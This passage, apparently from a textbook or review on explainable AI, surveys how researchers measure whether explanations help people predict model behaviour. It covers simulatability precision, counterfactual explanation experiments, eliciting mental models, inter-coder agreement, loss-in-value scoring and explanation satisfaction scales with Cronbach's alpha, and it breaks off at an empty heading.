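Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used altered inputs written to suit the explanation. In their main example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 says yes, and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says the opposite. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it gives the reader a wrong mental model of GPT-4.

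Chen and colleagues had language models write about ten altered questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question. For "Is it easy to find a café in Casablanca?", the explanation about pork implies nothing, so that question drops out. The remaining questions give two scores:

simulation precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

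simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Suppose the remaining questions are "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" A reader expects yes to both. If the model answers no to the first and yes to the second, simulation precision is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

One of the three similarity measures Chen and colleagues used divides the number of words two questions share by the total number of different words across the two. If we ignore words like "is" and "to", the two questions contain eight different words and share two, "find" and "Casablanca". Their similarity is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, so simulation generality is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. That seems high for two questions about pork in one city, partly because "hard" and "difficult" count as different words. The other two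 measures compare word sequences or numerical representations of meaning and give different values, so generality scores are comparable only if they are calculated with the same measure.

It can be difficult to decide what an explanation implies. One explanation gave the average lifespans of monkeys and humans as the reason a monkey would not outlive a human. Some people thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model would compare lifespans again. Others disagreed, because the explanation didn't give the lifespans of turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told people to treat the task as a logic problem, following the explanation wherever it was relevant and using their own general knowledge only to fill gaps.

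These instructions make the answers more consistent, but they also require a person to answer yes even if they suspect that GPT-4 will contradict itself about pork belly. Simulation precision therefore measures whether the model behaves as its explanation implies, and is only indirect evidence of what readers expect.

It also lacks two of the controls in Hase and Bansal's tests. Participants don't have to answer every question, so a narrow explanation can get a perfect precision score from the few it covers. Simulation generality is meant to reveal such narrowness, but it measures how varied the covered questions are, not what share of all the questions the explanation covers. The test also had no group that answered without explanations. Many people would guess without GPT-4's explanation that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, so a precision score doesn't measure how much the explanation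 helped.

### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two datasets. One contained yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In the other, the model had to pick which of two replies to a post people would prefer. The models either wrote their reasoning before the answer or explained the answer afterwards. For the yes-or-no questions, three crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test judged each altered question. For the task of choosing between replies, GPT-4 replaced the human judges.

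| Simulation precision | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, explanation afterwards | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (human judges) | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferred replies (GPT-4 as judge) | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

On the yes-or-no questions, the explanations led people to the wrong answer about one time in five. Putting the reasoning first made little difference. Averaged over the two models, it lowered precision by about 1 point on the yes-or-no questions and raised it by about 1 point on the preferred replies. The paper's text swaps these two results.

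To check the measure, Chen and colleagues took yes-or-no questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the other answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the judges were following the explanations and not just guessing from general knowledge. But this compares ordinary explanations with misleading ones, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary explanation helps people compared with none.

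Each person wrote an explanation and later answered the altered questions. Their answers matched what the explanation implied 91.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions. People may have remembered what they wrote and kept their answers consistent with it, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

The higher precision on preferred replies is also hard to interpret. The models were less accurate on that task (66.7% compared with 75.9%), and Chen and colleagues conclude that easier tasks do not guarantee more precise explanations. However, the two datasets had different judges, so part of the gap in precision may come from using GPT-4 instead of people. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but on the preferred replies people agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.265 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

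People could infer an answer to 58.7% of the questions written to suit the explanation, only slightly more than the 55.9% for questions from Polyjuice, a program that alters a question without using the explanation. The main benefit of using the explanation was that the questions were more varied.

Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between how plausible people found an explanation and how precise it was. People rated the plausibility of four explanations of each answer, and the average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings alone can't explain the result. But each precision score was based on only about six questions, so noise in those scores may have hidden a modest relationship.

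Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make its behavior easier to predict. Their results support this warning, but they did not test it by training a model this way. They also tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the precision figures may not hold for newer models.

### From yes-or-no answers to generated text

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so simulation precision needs a different definition when a model writes free text. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into separate points and checked how many of them appeared in the model's new output:

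precision = points from the explanation that appear in the new output ÷ all points in the explanation

Suppose a model explains that its summary of a news story should include the key event and a quotation. An altered story counts only if it contains everything the explanation mentions, so we could use a story about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics that contains a quotation. If the new summary mentions the ceremony but quotes nobody, precision is 1 ÷ 2.

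In the other task, medical advice, the explanation linked a patient's details to suggestions. An altered question counted if it contained all the original patient details. Precision was the share of the original suggestions that appeared in the new answer.

Students checked the points for GPT-4 Turbo. In a larger automated evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo did the checking for three other models.

| Model being explained | Points checked by | News, reasoning first | News, explanation afterwards | Medical, reasoning first | Medical, explanation afterwards |
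|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Students | 81% | 89% | 51% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 84% | 48% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 78% | 46% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 66% | 56% | 66% |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models explain themselves better on tasks that rely on skill, such as summarizing news, than on tasks that rely on knowledge, such as giving medical advice. Most of the results in the table fit this conclusion, although Llama 3 scored 66% on both tasks when it explained its output afterwards. The study tested only one task of each type, so the gap could also come from other differences between news and medicine.

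The news scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Anyone would expect a summary to include the key event, so a high score may reflect what people already know about summaries. The students also checked only whether each point appeared in the altered input and the new output. They made no predictions, and the formula instead assumed that a reader would expect every point to appear again.

That assumption is doubtful for medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise who adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement. The model might then advise them to stop taking the supplement rather than to warm up longer. A sensible reader could expect the advice to change, but the formula would count every missing suggestion as a failure.

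The medical task also had practical problems. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations into points correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and in one case it listed a possible cause, heat-induced asthma, as a symptom. Only 52 of its 90 altered medical questions contained all the necessary details. Limpijankit and colleagues found that precision rose to 100% when the model was given the original explanation while writing the new output, and they take this as evidence that the low scores come from the model's behavior. The result shows that the scoring can detect an output that follows the explanation, but not that a reader would expect the old suggestions in the new answer.

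The explanations also appeared more general for news (a score of about 0.5) than for medicine (about 0.2). At least some of this difference comes from the prompts, which contained instructions to explain summaries in abstract terms and medical suggestions in terms of the patient's details.

Chen and colleagues suggested a design that would make people predict the model's behavior. A participant reads the explanation, then tries to pick out the model's real summary of the altered input from among fake ones. With one real summary and three fakes, guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a group without the explanation would provide a baseline. The fakes would need careful writing. For example, if the explanation is that names are important, the fakes should leave names out.

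### Do counterfactual explanations help people predict?

Several experiments have used forward tests to find out whether counterfactual explanations improve people's predictions as well as their ratings.

In the 2022 experiment by Warren and colleagues, 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They predicted its decision in 40 cases, with feedback after each prediction, then in 40 more without feedback. One group's feedback included counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. A second group got causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." The control group saw only the decision.

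| Group | Prediction accuracy | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanations | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations significantly improved the accuracy of participants' predictions, by 4.6 points, compared with showing the decision alone, but did not significantly change satisfaction or trust. Compared with causal explanations, they significantly raised satisfaction and trust but not accuracy. Without the control group that saw only the decision, researchers could have reported that people preferred counterfactual explanations and missed their small effect on accuracy.

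The accuracy figures combine both sets of 40 predictions. At least during the first set, participants could answer "Don't know", so some of the 4.6 points may reflect a greater willingness to guess.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran a similar experiment with 177 people, who rated the helpfulness of each explanation as they read it. Half used the alcohol app, and the others used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemicals app used the same cases with unfamiliar labels, such as pH instead of units of alcohol. People again rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted no more accurately with them. On average, people's predictions were 66% accurate for the alcohol app and 56% for the chemicals app.

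The wording of the explanations may have limited what people could learn. The explanations referred to drinking "more units" or "fewer units" without giving a number, and the cases were all close to the legal limit, where the exact number matters.

Celar and Byrne then reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations and tested 184 new people. Accuracy at predicting the alcohol app's decisions fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. People had just seen 16 cases in which the app was wrong, but many still predicted the answer they believed was right.

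Comparing the normal and reversed apps also gives a rough idea of how much people learned from using them. If people had relied only on what they already knew about alcohol, a score of 66% with the normal app would have become 34% with the reversed one. The actual score was 42%, 8 points higher. If learning helped equally with both apps, it added about 4 points to each score, and existing knowledge accounted for about 12 of the 16 points above chance with the normal app. The chemical app gives the same estimate for learning, about 4 points, but only 2 points for existing knowledge. These estimates are approximate because they compare different groups of people, but they suggest that a forward test in a familiar domain can largely measure what people knew beforehand.

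Counterfactual explanations did better when people made their own decisions. In another of Celar and Byrne's experiments, 173 people imagined that each new case described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual than after causal explanations. But counterfactual explanations led to better decisions on only eight of the 16 cases, and causal ones did so on six. Counterfactual explanations helped more when the app judged the situation safe, and causal ones helped more when it judged the situation unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome, whether that outcome happened or could have happened.

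A single counterfactual explanation describes one change to one case, so people have to find the pattern across cases themselves. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) tried to make the pattern easier to see. For a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000, ordinary explanations gave each person a different target, such as 50 hours of work a week for Tom and 62 for Mary. Group explanations gave similar people the same target, such as 50 hours for both.

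The 207 participants learned from 40 cases with explanations and then predicted 40 new ones. Warren and colleagues report that the group explanations produced "modest but definite improvements" in understanding. Participants in all three conditions received counterfactual explanations, and those in one condition also received a hint that the person belonged to a group of similar people. The experiment can therefore show whether one form of counterfactual explanation works better than another, but not how much either helps compared with no explanation.

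## Drawing out a person's mental model of the system

Two people with the same prediction score can believe different things about the model. Suppose the loan model refuses applicants who missed two or more payments and earn under $40,000, and approves everyone else. One clerk has worked this out, but another thinks the model refuses everyone who earns under $40,000. If every low earner in the test also missed two or more payments, both clerks can score 16 out of 16. The second clerk will wrongly predict a refusal when a low earner with no missed payments applies.

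An experimenter who had thought of this mistake could have put such an applicant in the test. Asking people what they believe can also reveal mistakes that nobody thought of.

In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman review methods for drawing out a person's mental model of a system. They recommend using more than one, because a person can do well on one task and badly on another. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. In another, people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

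*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the review, treats the idea that good performance indicates a good mental model as a hypothesis to test. Both versions suggest drawing out the mental models of 10 to 12 participants and, if better models go with better performance, measuring only performance in later studies. That is too few people to justify no longer measuring mental models. With 12 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. A group of this size is more useful for identifying misconceptions.

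### Seven ways to ask

| Method | What the participant does | What it yields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Talks through their thoughts while doing the task | A detailed record of their reasoning as it happens | Transcripts take a long time to analyze |
| Retrospection | Describes their reasoning afterwards, perhaps while watching a replay | Reasons for particular answers, without interrupting the task | People overestimate how well they understand complex systems |
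| Structured interview | Answers prepared questions about the system | Information on the points the researcher cares about | Results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill |
| Diagram | Draws the system's parts and how they are connected | A thorough picture that can include causes and sequences | Drawing takes time |
| Self-explanation | Explains the system in their own words | An account the researcher can compare with a correct one | Explaining improves understanding, so the measurement changes what it measures |
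| Nearest description | Picks the written description closest to what they believe | A quick answer that needs no interpretation | The person's actual belief may not be on the list |
| Spotting errors | Looks for deliberate mistakes in a description | The false statements they accept | People may explain a mistake away |

The second clerk would probably reveal the misconception quickly by thinking aloud. "She earns 28,000, so no" shows that the clerk did not consider missed payments. The nearest-description method would catch the same mistake only if one of the options was "The model refuses everyone who earns under $40,000." Researchers can get good options by interviewing a few people first and using their wrong answers.

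The researcher could test for the mistake by including the sentence "The model refuses low earners even if they have never missed a payment" in a flawed description of the model. A clerk who doesn't correct it probably shares the belief. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people defend a simplified understanding with arguments it calls knowledge shields. For example, the clerk might see the model approve a low earner and decide that this applicant must have been a special case.

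Interviewers can also ask about failures. One question in the review is whether the person can imagine circumstances in which the system would make a bad decision. The person can't answer this by repeating the explanation as easily as they could answer a question about how the system works.

Participants should normally take the prediction test before they describe how they think the system works, because explaining a system themselves helps them understand it. Thinking aloud has to happen during the test, though, and there is evidence that it changes how people behave.

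### Turning answers into data

To score free answers, a researcher first splits the correct account of the system into separate statements. *Measures for explainable AI* splits an expert's three-sentence account of a car's cruise control into six statements, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. For the loan model, the rule splits into five statements.

Suppose a participant writes: "It looks at missed payments and income. Miss two and you're refused, unless you earn a lot. It also marks you down for big debts and for being new in your job."

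| Statement in the correct account | In the participant's answer? |
|---|---|
| The model uses missed payments | Yes |
| The model uses income | Yes |
| Two missed payments are enough to meet the first condition | Yes |
| The income limit is $40,000 | No, "a lot" is too vague |
| The model refuses only if both conditions hold | Yes |

The answer contains four of the five correct statements, so its completeness is 80%. It also contains two false statements, about debts and jobs, so four of its six statements are correct, or 67%. Researchers should report both figures. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests calculating how much of the user's account also appears in the expert's and treats the result as a sign of completeness. Read literally, this calculation gives the second figure, so a person who made only one statement would score 100% if it was true.

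Researchers can also use the participant's false beliefs to predict specific errors. They may expect that clearing an applicant's debt would help, so a counterfactual test that changes only the debt would show whether the participant's predictions match what they wrote.

Researchers have to decide whether "a lot" counts as stating the income limit. They settle such questions in advance with a coding scheme, which lists each statement to look for, called a code, with a definition and examples of what counts. Two people then apply the scheme independently to the same answers, preferably without knowing which explanation each participant saw.

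Suppose two coders read 50 answers and decide whether each one states that both conditions must hold.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of 50 answers, or 84%. But two people who said yes and no at random, as often as these coders do, would also agree on many answers. They would both say yes 15/50 × 17/50 = 10.2% of the time and both say no 35/50 × 33/50 = 46.2% of the time, for a total of 56.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

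kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.564) ÷ (1 − 0.564) = 0.63. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare codes. Suppose two coders check 50 answers for a particular statement. Both find it in one answer, each finds it in two answers where the other does not, and both find it absent from the remaining 45. They agree on 92% of the answers, but kappa is only 0.29 because nearly all of their agreement is on answers that plainly lack the statement.

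When kappa is low, the coders discuss their disagreements, revise the definitions and try again on new answers. A high kappa shows that they apply the scheme consistently, but if the researcher's account of the AI model is wrong, they will consistently give people credit for wrong beliefs.

### What people learned about a game-playing agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, collected both descriptions and predictions from 124 people with no AI training. Participants watched an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, play a simple war game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

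Participants first predicted which area the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw its choice, along with any explanation their group received. One group saw heat maps of what the agent was focusing on. A second saw reward bars, which broke down the score the agent expected from each action into types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

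The researchers scored these descriptions with 18 codes. Four basic concepts, such as that the agent tried to maximize its score, were worth 25% each. The researchers added small bonuses for extra insights and made small deductions for errors. Changing the size of these adjustments had little effect on the comparison between groups.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = .005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without heat maps, also did better than those who saw no reward bars (p = .012). The corresponding difference for heat maps was not significant (p = .086).

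The codes give some idea of what people learned from each explanation. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximized its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed a flaw that Anderson and colleagues call paranoia had also seen reward bars. The agent expected heavy penalties for hitting allies even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked allies at random during training. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen heat maps. This last result is weak evidence, because about half of all participants saw heat maps, and 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

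The tutorial described reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so the result for score maximization may also partly reflect some participants repeating this description without working anything out. Repetition is less likely to explain the paranoia finding, because people had to notice something odd in the bars themselves.

Two researchers independently coded 20% of the data and reached over 80% agreement on the Jaccard index. One of them then coded the rest. The Jaccard index divides the number of times both coders assigned a code by the number of times at least one did. For the 50 answers in the kappa example, it would be 12 ÷ (12 + 3 + 5) = 60%. It ignores answers to which neither coder gave the code, so rare codes don't inflate it, but it doesn't correct for chance agreement. The 20% sample is about 25 of the 124 answers and would contain only one or two mentions of paranoia,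 so the check provides little evidence of how reliably the researchers could identify that code.

The predictions led to a different conclusion from the descriptions. No explanation was best for all 14 decisions, and participants did not improve as they went on. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately and the control group most accurately. At one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A researcher with only the descriptions would have recommended showing both explanations without seeing these drawbacks.

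### Scoring near misses

Part of the difficulty with the predictions was that some decisions were so easy that most people predicted them correctly, while others fooled almost everyone. Neither kind shows much difference between groups. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, propose giving partial credit based on how good the agent considers each action:

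loss in value = agent's estimate for the action it chose − agent's estimate for the action the person predicted

At the first decision in Anderson and colleagues' game, the agent's three best options had estimated values of 31, −28 and −284 points, and it chose the best one.

| Predicted action | Agent's estimate | Right or wrong | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 31 | Right | 31 − 31 = 0 |
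| Second best | −28 | Wrong | 31 − (−28) = 59 |
| Third best | −284 | Wrong | 31 − (−284) = 315 |

Right-or-wrong scoring treats the last two predictions as equally bad, but loss in value shows that one was a much nearer miss. Researchers can use loss in value only if the model gives a value for every option they need to score, as a classifier does when it gives a probability for each class. They can't use it with systems that reveal only their final choice.

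A small loss doesn't necessarily mean the person understands the agent. If the agent plays well, a good player can lose little by predicting the best move, just as the loan officer scored well by predicting the true answer. Averages can also mislead, since one 315-point mistake adds more to the total than five 59-point ones.

Koujalgi and colleagues got little from the new measures. In their own study, 86 people each made four predictions about an agent playing a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Ten people got the first prediction right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. The team found no significant differences between the eight groups when they scored predictions as right or wrong. When they instead scored each predicted move by how far down the agent's ranking it was, they found one significant difference, on the first prediction (p = .042). Across four predictions and several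 measures, a single result like this could easily be due to chance. The team also rescored Anderson and colleagues' data and found no significant differences between groups. They write that it is unclear whether their techniques are good enough.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, had more success with a similar game. They showed 34 people the original explanations of an agent's moves and 35 people a redesigned version. Each person made 17 predictions. The researchers used the absolute value of the loss, so every deviation from the agent's choice counted as an error. The two versions differed visibly on six predictions when scored by loss in value, compared with one when scored as right or wrong.

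The six predictions pointed to a problem with the redesign, which included a list of the five moves the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. Over a third of the people who had the list said it was useful. On three of the six predictions, the game was still going in the same direction and the list was a good guide. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people with the list chose its outdated moves significantly more often than people without it. An average over all 17 predictions could have hidden this problem, because the gains and losses would partly cancel out.

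Hamid and colleagues identified the six differences from charts and did not test each one for significance. A finer measure can also pick up more random variation, so finding six differences instead of one does not by itself prove that the measure is better. The participants' comments and their choice of outdated moves are more convincing because they explain why the differences occurred.

### Quizzes and choosing between models

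A comprehension quiz has fixed right answers, so researchers don't have to code the responses. But it is hard to write questions that people can't answer by copying from the explanation. For example, "Does the model use missed payments?" doesn't test understanding if the participant has a chart with "missed payments" at the top.

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. In one example, a short program prints a song counting down from 99 bottles. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while someone with deep comprehension may notice that it will eventually print "1 bottles."

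Quiz questions can test for the deeper kind by asking about consequences that the explanation doesn't state. For the loan model, a quiz could ask, "Someone who earns $30,000 and has never missed a payment misses one. Does the decision change?" The answer is no, because the model refuses only after two missed payments. The second clerk would also answer no, but only because they expected a refusal even before the missed payment, so the quiz should also ask what the decision is.

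In a model-choice test, people use explanations to pick the best of several models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one in *Conversational Explanations* to test whether people understand explanations better when they can ask questions about them. Their 60 participants saw five images. For each image, three classifiers gave the same label but different explanations, and participants chose the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new images. The correct choice had an accuracy of 84.1%, and the others 71.6% and 56.5%.

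Between two rounds of this test, one group discussed an explanation with EMCEE, a chat system the researchers had trained for this purpose. A second group did the same with LLaVA-1.5, the general model EMCEE is based on, and a control group spent 15 minutes studying the explanation alone. Each group had 20 people, five for each of four feature attribution methods. The table averages the results over the four methods.

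| Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Change in self-rated understanding (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +1.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | +0.80 |
| Studying alone | 45% | 47% | −0.05 |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The EMCEE group gained 21 points and the control group gained 2, a statistically significant difference (p = .007). That 19-point difference is a large effect for a short conversation. Gains ranged from 12 points for Grad-CAM to 32 for SHAP, but these figures are rough because there were only five people per method.

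The conversations were helpful even though some of the answers were false. Three annotators judged 30 of EMCEE's answers and rated 80% to 87% of them factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for LLaVA-1.5. The annotators' agreement was 0.675, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders.

The test may not have measured understanding of the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues chose images for which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations, meaning ones that highlighted distinctive features of the object and avoided irrelevant ones. Participants could therefore succeed by judging which heat map looked most plausible. The scores before the conversations fit this interpretation. People chose correctly 76% to 80% of the time with Grad-CAM but only 20% to 24% of the time with Integrated Gradients, which is worse than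 guessing. EMCEE may have taught people how to read the less intuitive heat maps, which is useful but does not show that they could predict what any of the classifiers would do.

Zhang and colleagues rejected the usual accuracy tests because people can classify everyday images without an explanation. Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf task avoids this problem because it also tests people on the model's mistakes.

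## Building and using explanation satisfaction scales

A satisfaction scale is a short questionnaire that people fill in after using a system and reading its explanations. It measures whether they found the explanations understandable, sufficient and useful. Unlike a quiz, it has no right answers, so a bank clerk who found a chart about missed payments clear and complete counts as satisfied even if the chart didn't accurately show how the system works.

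Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. This is close to self-rated understanding, but their questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, also covers whether users found the explanation useful.

### The scale and the checklist

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote an Explanation Goodness Checklist, which has almost the same content but a different purpose.

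| | Explanation Goodness Checklist | Explanation Satisfaction Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Researchers or domain experts who did not build the system | Participants in the study |
| When | Before anyone uses the system, or independently of its use | After working with the system and getting one or more explanations |
| About what | The properties of the explanation | Whether the explanation was enough for this person |
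| Answers | Yes or no to 7 statements | Agreement with 8 statements, from 1 to 5 |

The same explanation can do well on a yes/no checklist and badly on a satisfaction scale. An analyst from another bank might tick "yes" for sufficient detail because the chart lists every factor. The clerk, who has to tell an applicant how much more income would be enough, may find that the chart lacks that detail.

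On the satisfaction scale, participants rate how much they agree with eight statements. Four cover whether they understand from the explanation how the system works, and whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete. The other four cover whether it tells them how to use the system, helps with their goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it. Answers run from "I disagree strongly" (1) to "I agree strongly" (5), with a neutral midpoint, so the total lies between 8 and 40.

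People with different opinions of an explanation can give it the same total score. A clerk who found the chart clear but not very useful might give 5 to the four statements about clarity and 2 to the four about usefulness, for a total of 28. A clerk who found it useful but hard to follow could give the reverse ratings and reach the same total. Researchers who want to improve an explanation should therefore report the average for each statement as well as the total.

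Researchers should also say which version of the scale they used. The table in *Measures for explainable AI* omits the statement about when to trust the system, which leaves seven statements and a highest possible total of 35. It also has "I know how" the system works instead of "I understand how".

### How Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale

Hoffman and colleagues based nine draft statements on psychological research, including studies of trust in automated systems. At a meeting of explainable AI researchers held by the US defense research agency DARPA, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. This tested content validity, meaning whether the statements cover the concept they should.

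The usual summary of such judgments is the content validity ratio. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, give the standard formula:

content validity ratio = (experts who answered "essential" − half of all experts) ÷ half of all experts

Suppose 20 of 35 experts call a statement essential, 10 call it useful and 5 call it unnecessary. The ratio is (20 − 17.5) ÷ 17.5 = 0.14. Hoffman and colleagues also counted "useful" answers, which would raise the ratio to (30 − 17.5) ÷ 17.5 = 0.71. Even with this lenient count, their averages for different professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, around the minimum of 0.50 that they cite. They considered this reasonably high agreement for their sample size.

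Hoffman and colleagues dropped the statement "contains irrelevant details" because many of the experts found it confusing. It was the only statement for which agreement meant dissatisfaction. Agreeing with any of the remaining eight counts as satisfaction, so a participant who agrees with everything out of politeness or haste gets the same score as one who is very satisfied.

The other test checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers, who were students and junior researchers at the lead author's institute, rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell short of statistical significance (p <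 .08). An average of 42.75 is impossible on the eight-statement scale, which has a maximum of 40, so the volunteers may have answered the nine-statement draft.

Ratings of the bad explanations also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 11.46 compared with 3.40 for the good ones, so some volunteers may have been quite satisfied with them. One bad version claimed that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up earlier hurricanes that started in the same place. That is wrong but easy to follow, and a reader who doesn't know how forecasting works has no reason to give it a low rating.

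Hoffman and colleagues found that explainable AI researchers considered the scale's statements relevant and that a handful of people tended to rate better explanations higher. These findings support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the scale is valid.

### Cronbach's alpha

Papers that use a satisfaction scale usually report its reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the different statements. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, give the formula, where *k* is the number of statements:

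alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the statements ÷ variance of the totals)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four clerks rate three statements and then take a prediction test.

| | Understand | Satisfying | Complete | Total | Correct predictions out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 8 |
| Clerk B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
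| Clerk C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Clerk D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 | |

The three variances add up to 7.5, so alpha is 3 ÷ 2 × (1 − 7.5 ÷ 20.5) = 0.95. If the clerks' answers to the three statements had been unrelated, the variance of the totals would also have been 7.5, and alpha would have been 0. Alpha is high because clerks who rated one statement highly rated the others highly too.

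With an alpha of 0.95, this scale is very reliable by the usual standard of at least 0.7. Yet the two satisfied clerks predicted the model's output worse than the two dissatisfied ones. Their predictions don't affect alpha because they aren't part of the formula. A high alpha means that the answers agree with each other, which could be because all the statements measure understanding or because they all measure how much people enjoyed the chart.

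Alpha also rises with the number of statements. If the statements have equal variances, then:

alpha = *k* × average correlation ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

A long questionnaire can have a high Cronbach's alpha even if its statements have little in common. Thirty statements with an average correlation of only 0.2 give an alpha of 0.88, slightly higher than the 0.86 given by eight statements with an average correlation of 0.43.

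Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for their scale and an average correlation between statements of 0.71. These figures are inconsistent, because the formula for alpha gives about 0.95 when the average correlation is 0.71. Hoffman and colleagues also don't specify whose answers they used. If they used the experts' judgments of how essential each statement was, the alpha doesn't measure how consistently users answer.

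Two scales can each be reliable, with a high alpha, and still measure practically the same thing. This happened in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), in which Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues asked 166 people to rate explanations from a system that detects fake product reviews, using six short scales. The satisfaction scale had an alpha of 0.86 and the understandability scale 0.88, but the correlation between satisfaction and understandability, as estimated by their statistical model, was about 0.99.

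In a study by Naveed and colleagues, trust ratings correlated with satisfaction and understandability ratings at 0.95 or more. Only mental effort ratings correlated weakly with the others, at 0.21 to 0.35. Naveed and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a person's overall impression influences every answer. They kept the scales separate because earlier research treats them as different concepts, but they call any differences between them provisional. When scales correlate this strongly, readers should probably count reported gains in satisfaction, understandability and trust as one gain.

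### Other questionnaires

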